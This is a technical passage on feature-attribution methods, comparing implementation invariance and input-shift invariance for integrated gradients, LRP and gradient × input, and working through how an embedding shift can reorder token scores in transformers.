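The two networks have the same output for every input and differ only in that g subtracts the 1 one layer earlier. At the input (3, 1), both output 1, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. If its denominator leaves out the biases, LRP with a zero root gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g.

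A method can satisfy either axiom without the other. Gradient × input is implementation invariant because it depends only on the function and the input, but it fails the shift test. Guided backpropagation passes the shift test, but its map can change when someone rewrites the network without changing the function it computes. The gradient satisfies both axioms, and the zero-root version of LRP just described satisfies neither.

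A failure of implementation invariance is easier to interpret than a failure of the shift test. The two networks compute the same function and are given the same input and baseline, so any difference between their explanations must come from the method. In the shift test, the explanations may differ because the baseline was not shifted with the input.

### What a shift means for tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each numbered in a fixed list. Adding 1 to these numbers would replace each token with an unrelated one. The test must therefore shift the embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token. The experimenter can cancel the shift by adjusting the learned position vectors, as in a vision transformer, or in a separate layer.

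Users want one score per token, which gradient × input usually provides by summing over the components of the token's embedding. A token with embedding e and gradient g scores e·g, and a shift of m changes this to e·g + m·g. Suppose one token has e = (1, 0) and g = (2, 1), and another has e = (0, 1) and g = (1, 1). Their scores are 2 and 1. A shift of (−2, 2) changes them to 0 and 1, which reverses their order.

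A uniform shift can miss this failure. Many transformers use embeddings only after layer normalisation, which in its original form subtracts the average of a vector's components. In such a model, adding the same number to every component of a token's embedding does not affect the output, so the components of the gradient g sum to zero. For a uniform shift m, m·g is therefore zero, and the token's gradient × input score stays the same. The test needs a shift that varies between components, which Quantus does not offer.

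It is harder to say why a user should care about a constant shift in an embedding than about one in pixel values. Two engineers might store the same digits with different pixel ranges, but an embedding's zero point results from training, and the user never sees it.

The shift exposes the assumption that unimportant words have embeddings near zero, which underlies the usual baseline for text. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding, although it does not correspond to any valid input, because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. After a shift by m, those vectors lie near m, so the baseline should be m. A baseline taken from a real token, such as the padding token, shifts with the other embeddings, but whether it represents missing text depends on how the developers trained the model.

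Embeddings also allow transformations that have no obvious equivalent for pixels. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a model's embedding space can be rotated and its weights adjusted without changing any output. The rotation changes the scores of individual components, but the dot product e·g stays the same because the embedding e and its gradient g rotate together. Gradient × input, summed over each token's components, therefore survives any rotation, though not every shift. Summing the absolute values of a token's gradient components instead gives a score that survives every shift but not every rotation.

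No shift test on a transformer seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, although one inside a longer paper would be easy to miss. The predictions here for token inputs are therefore based only on algebra.
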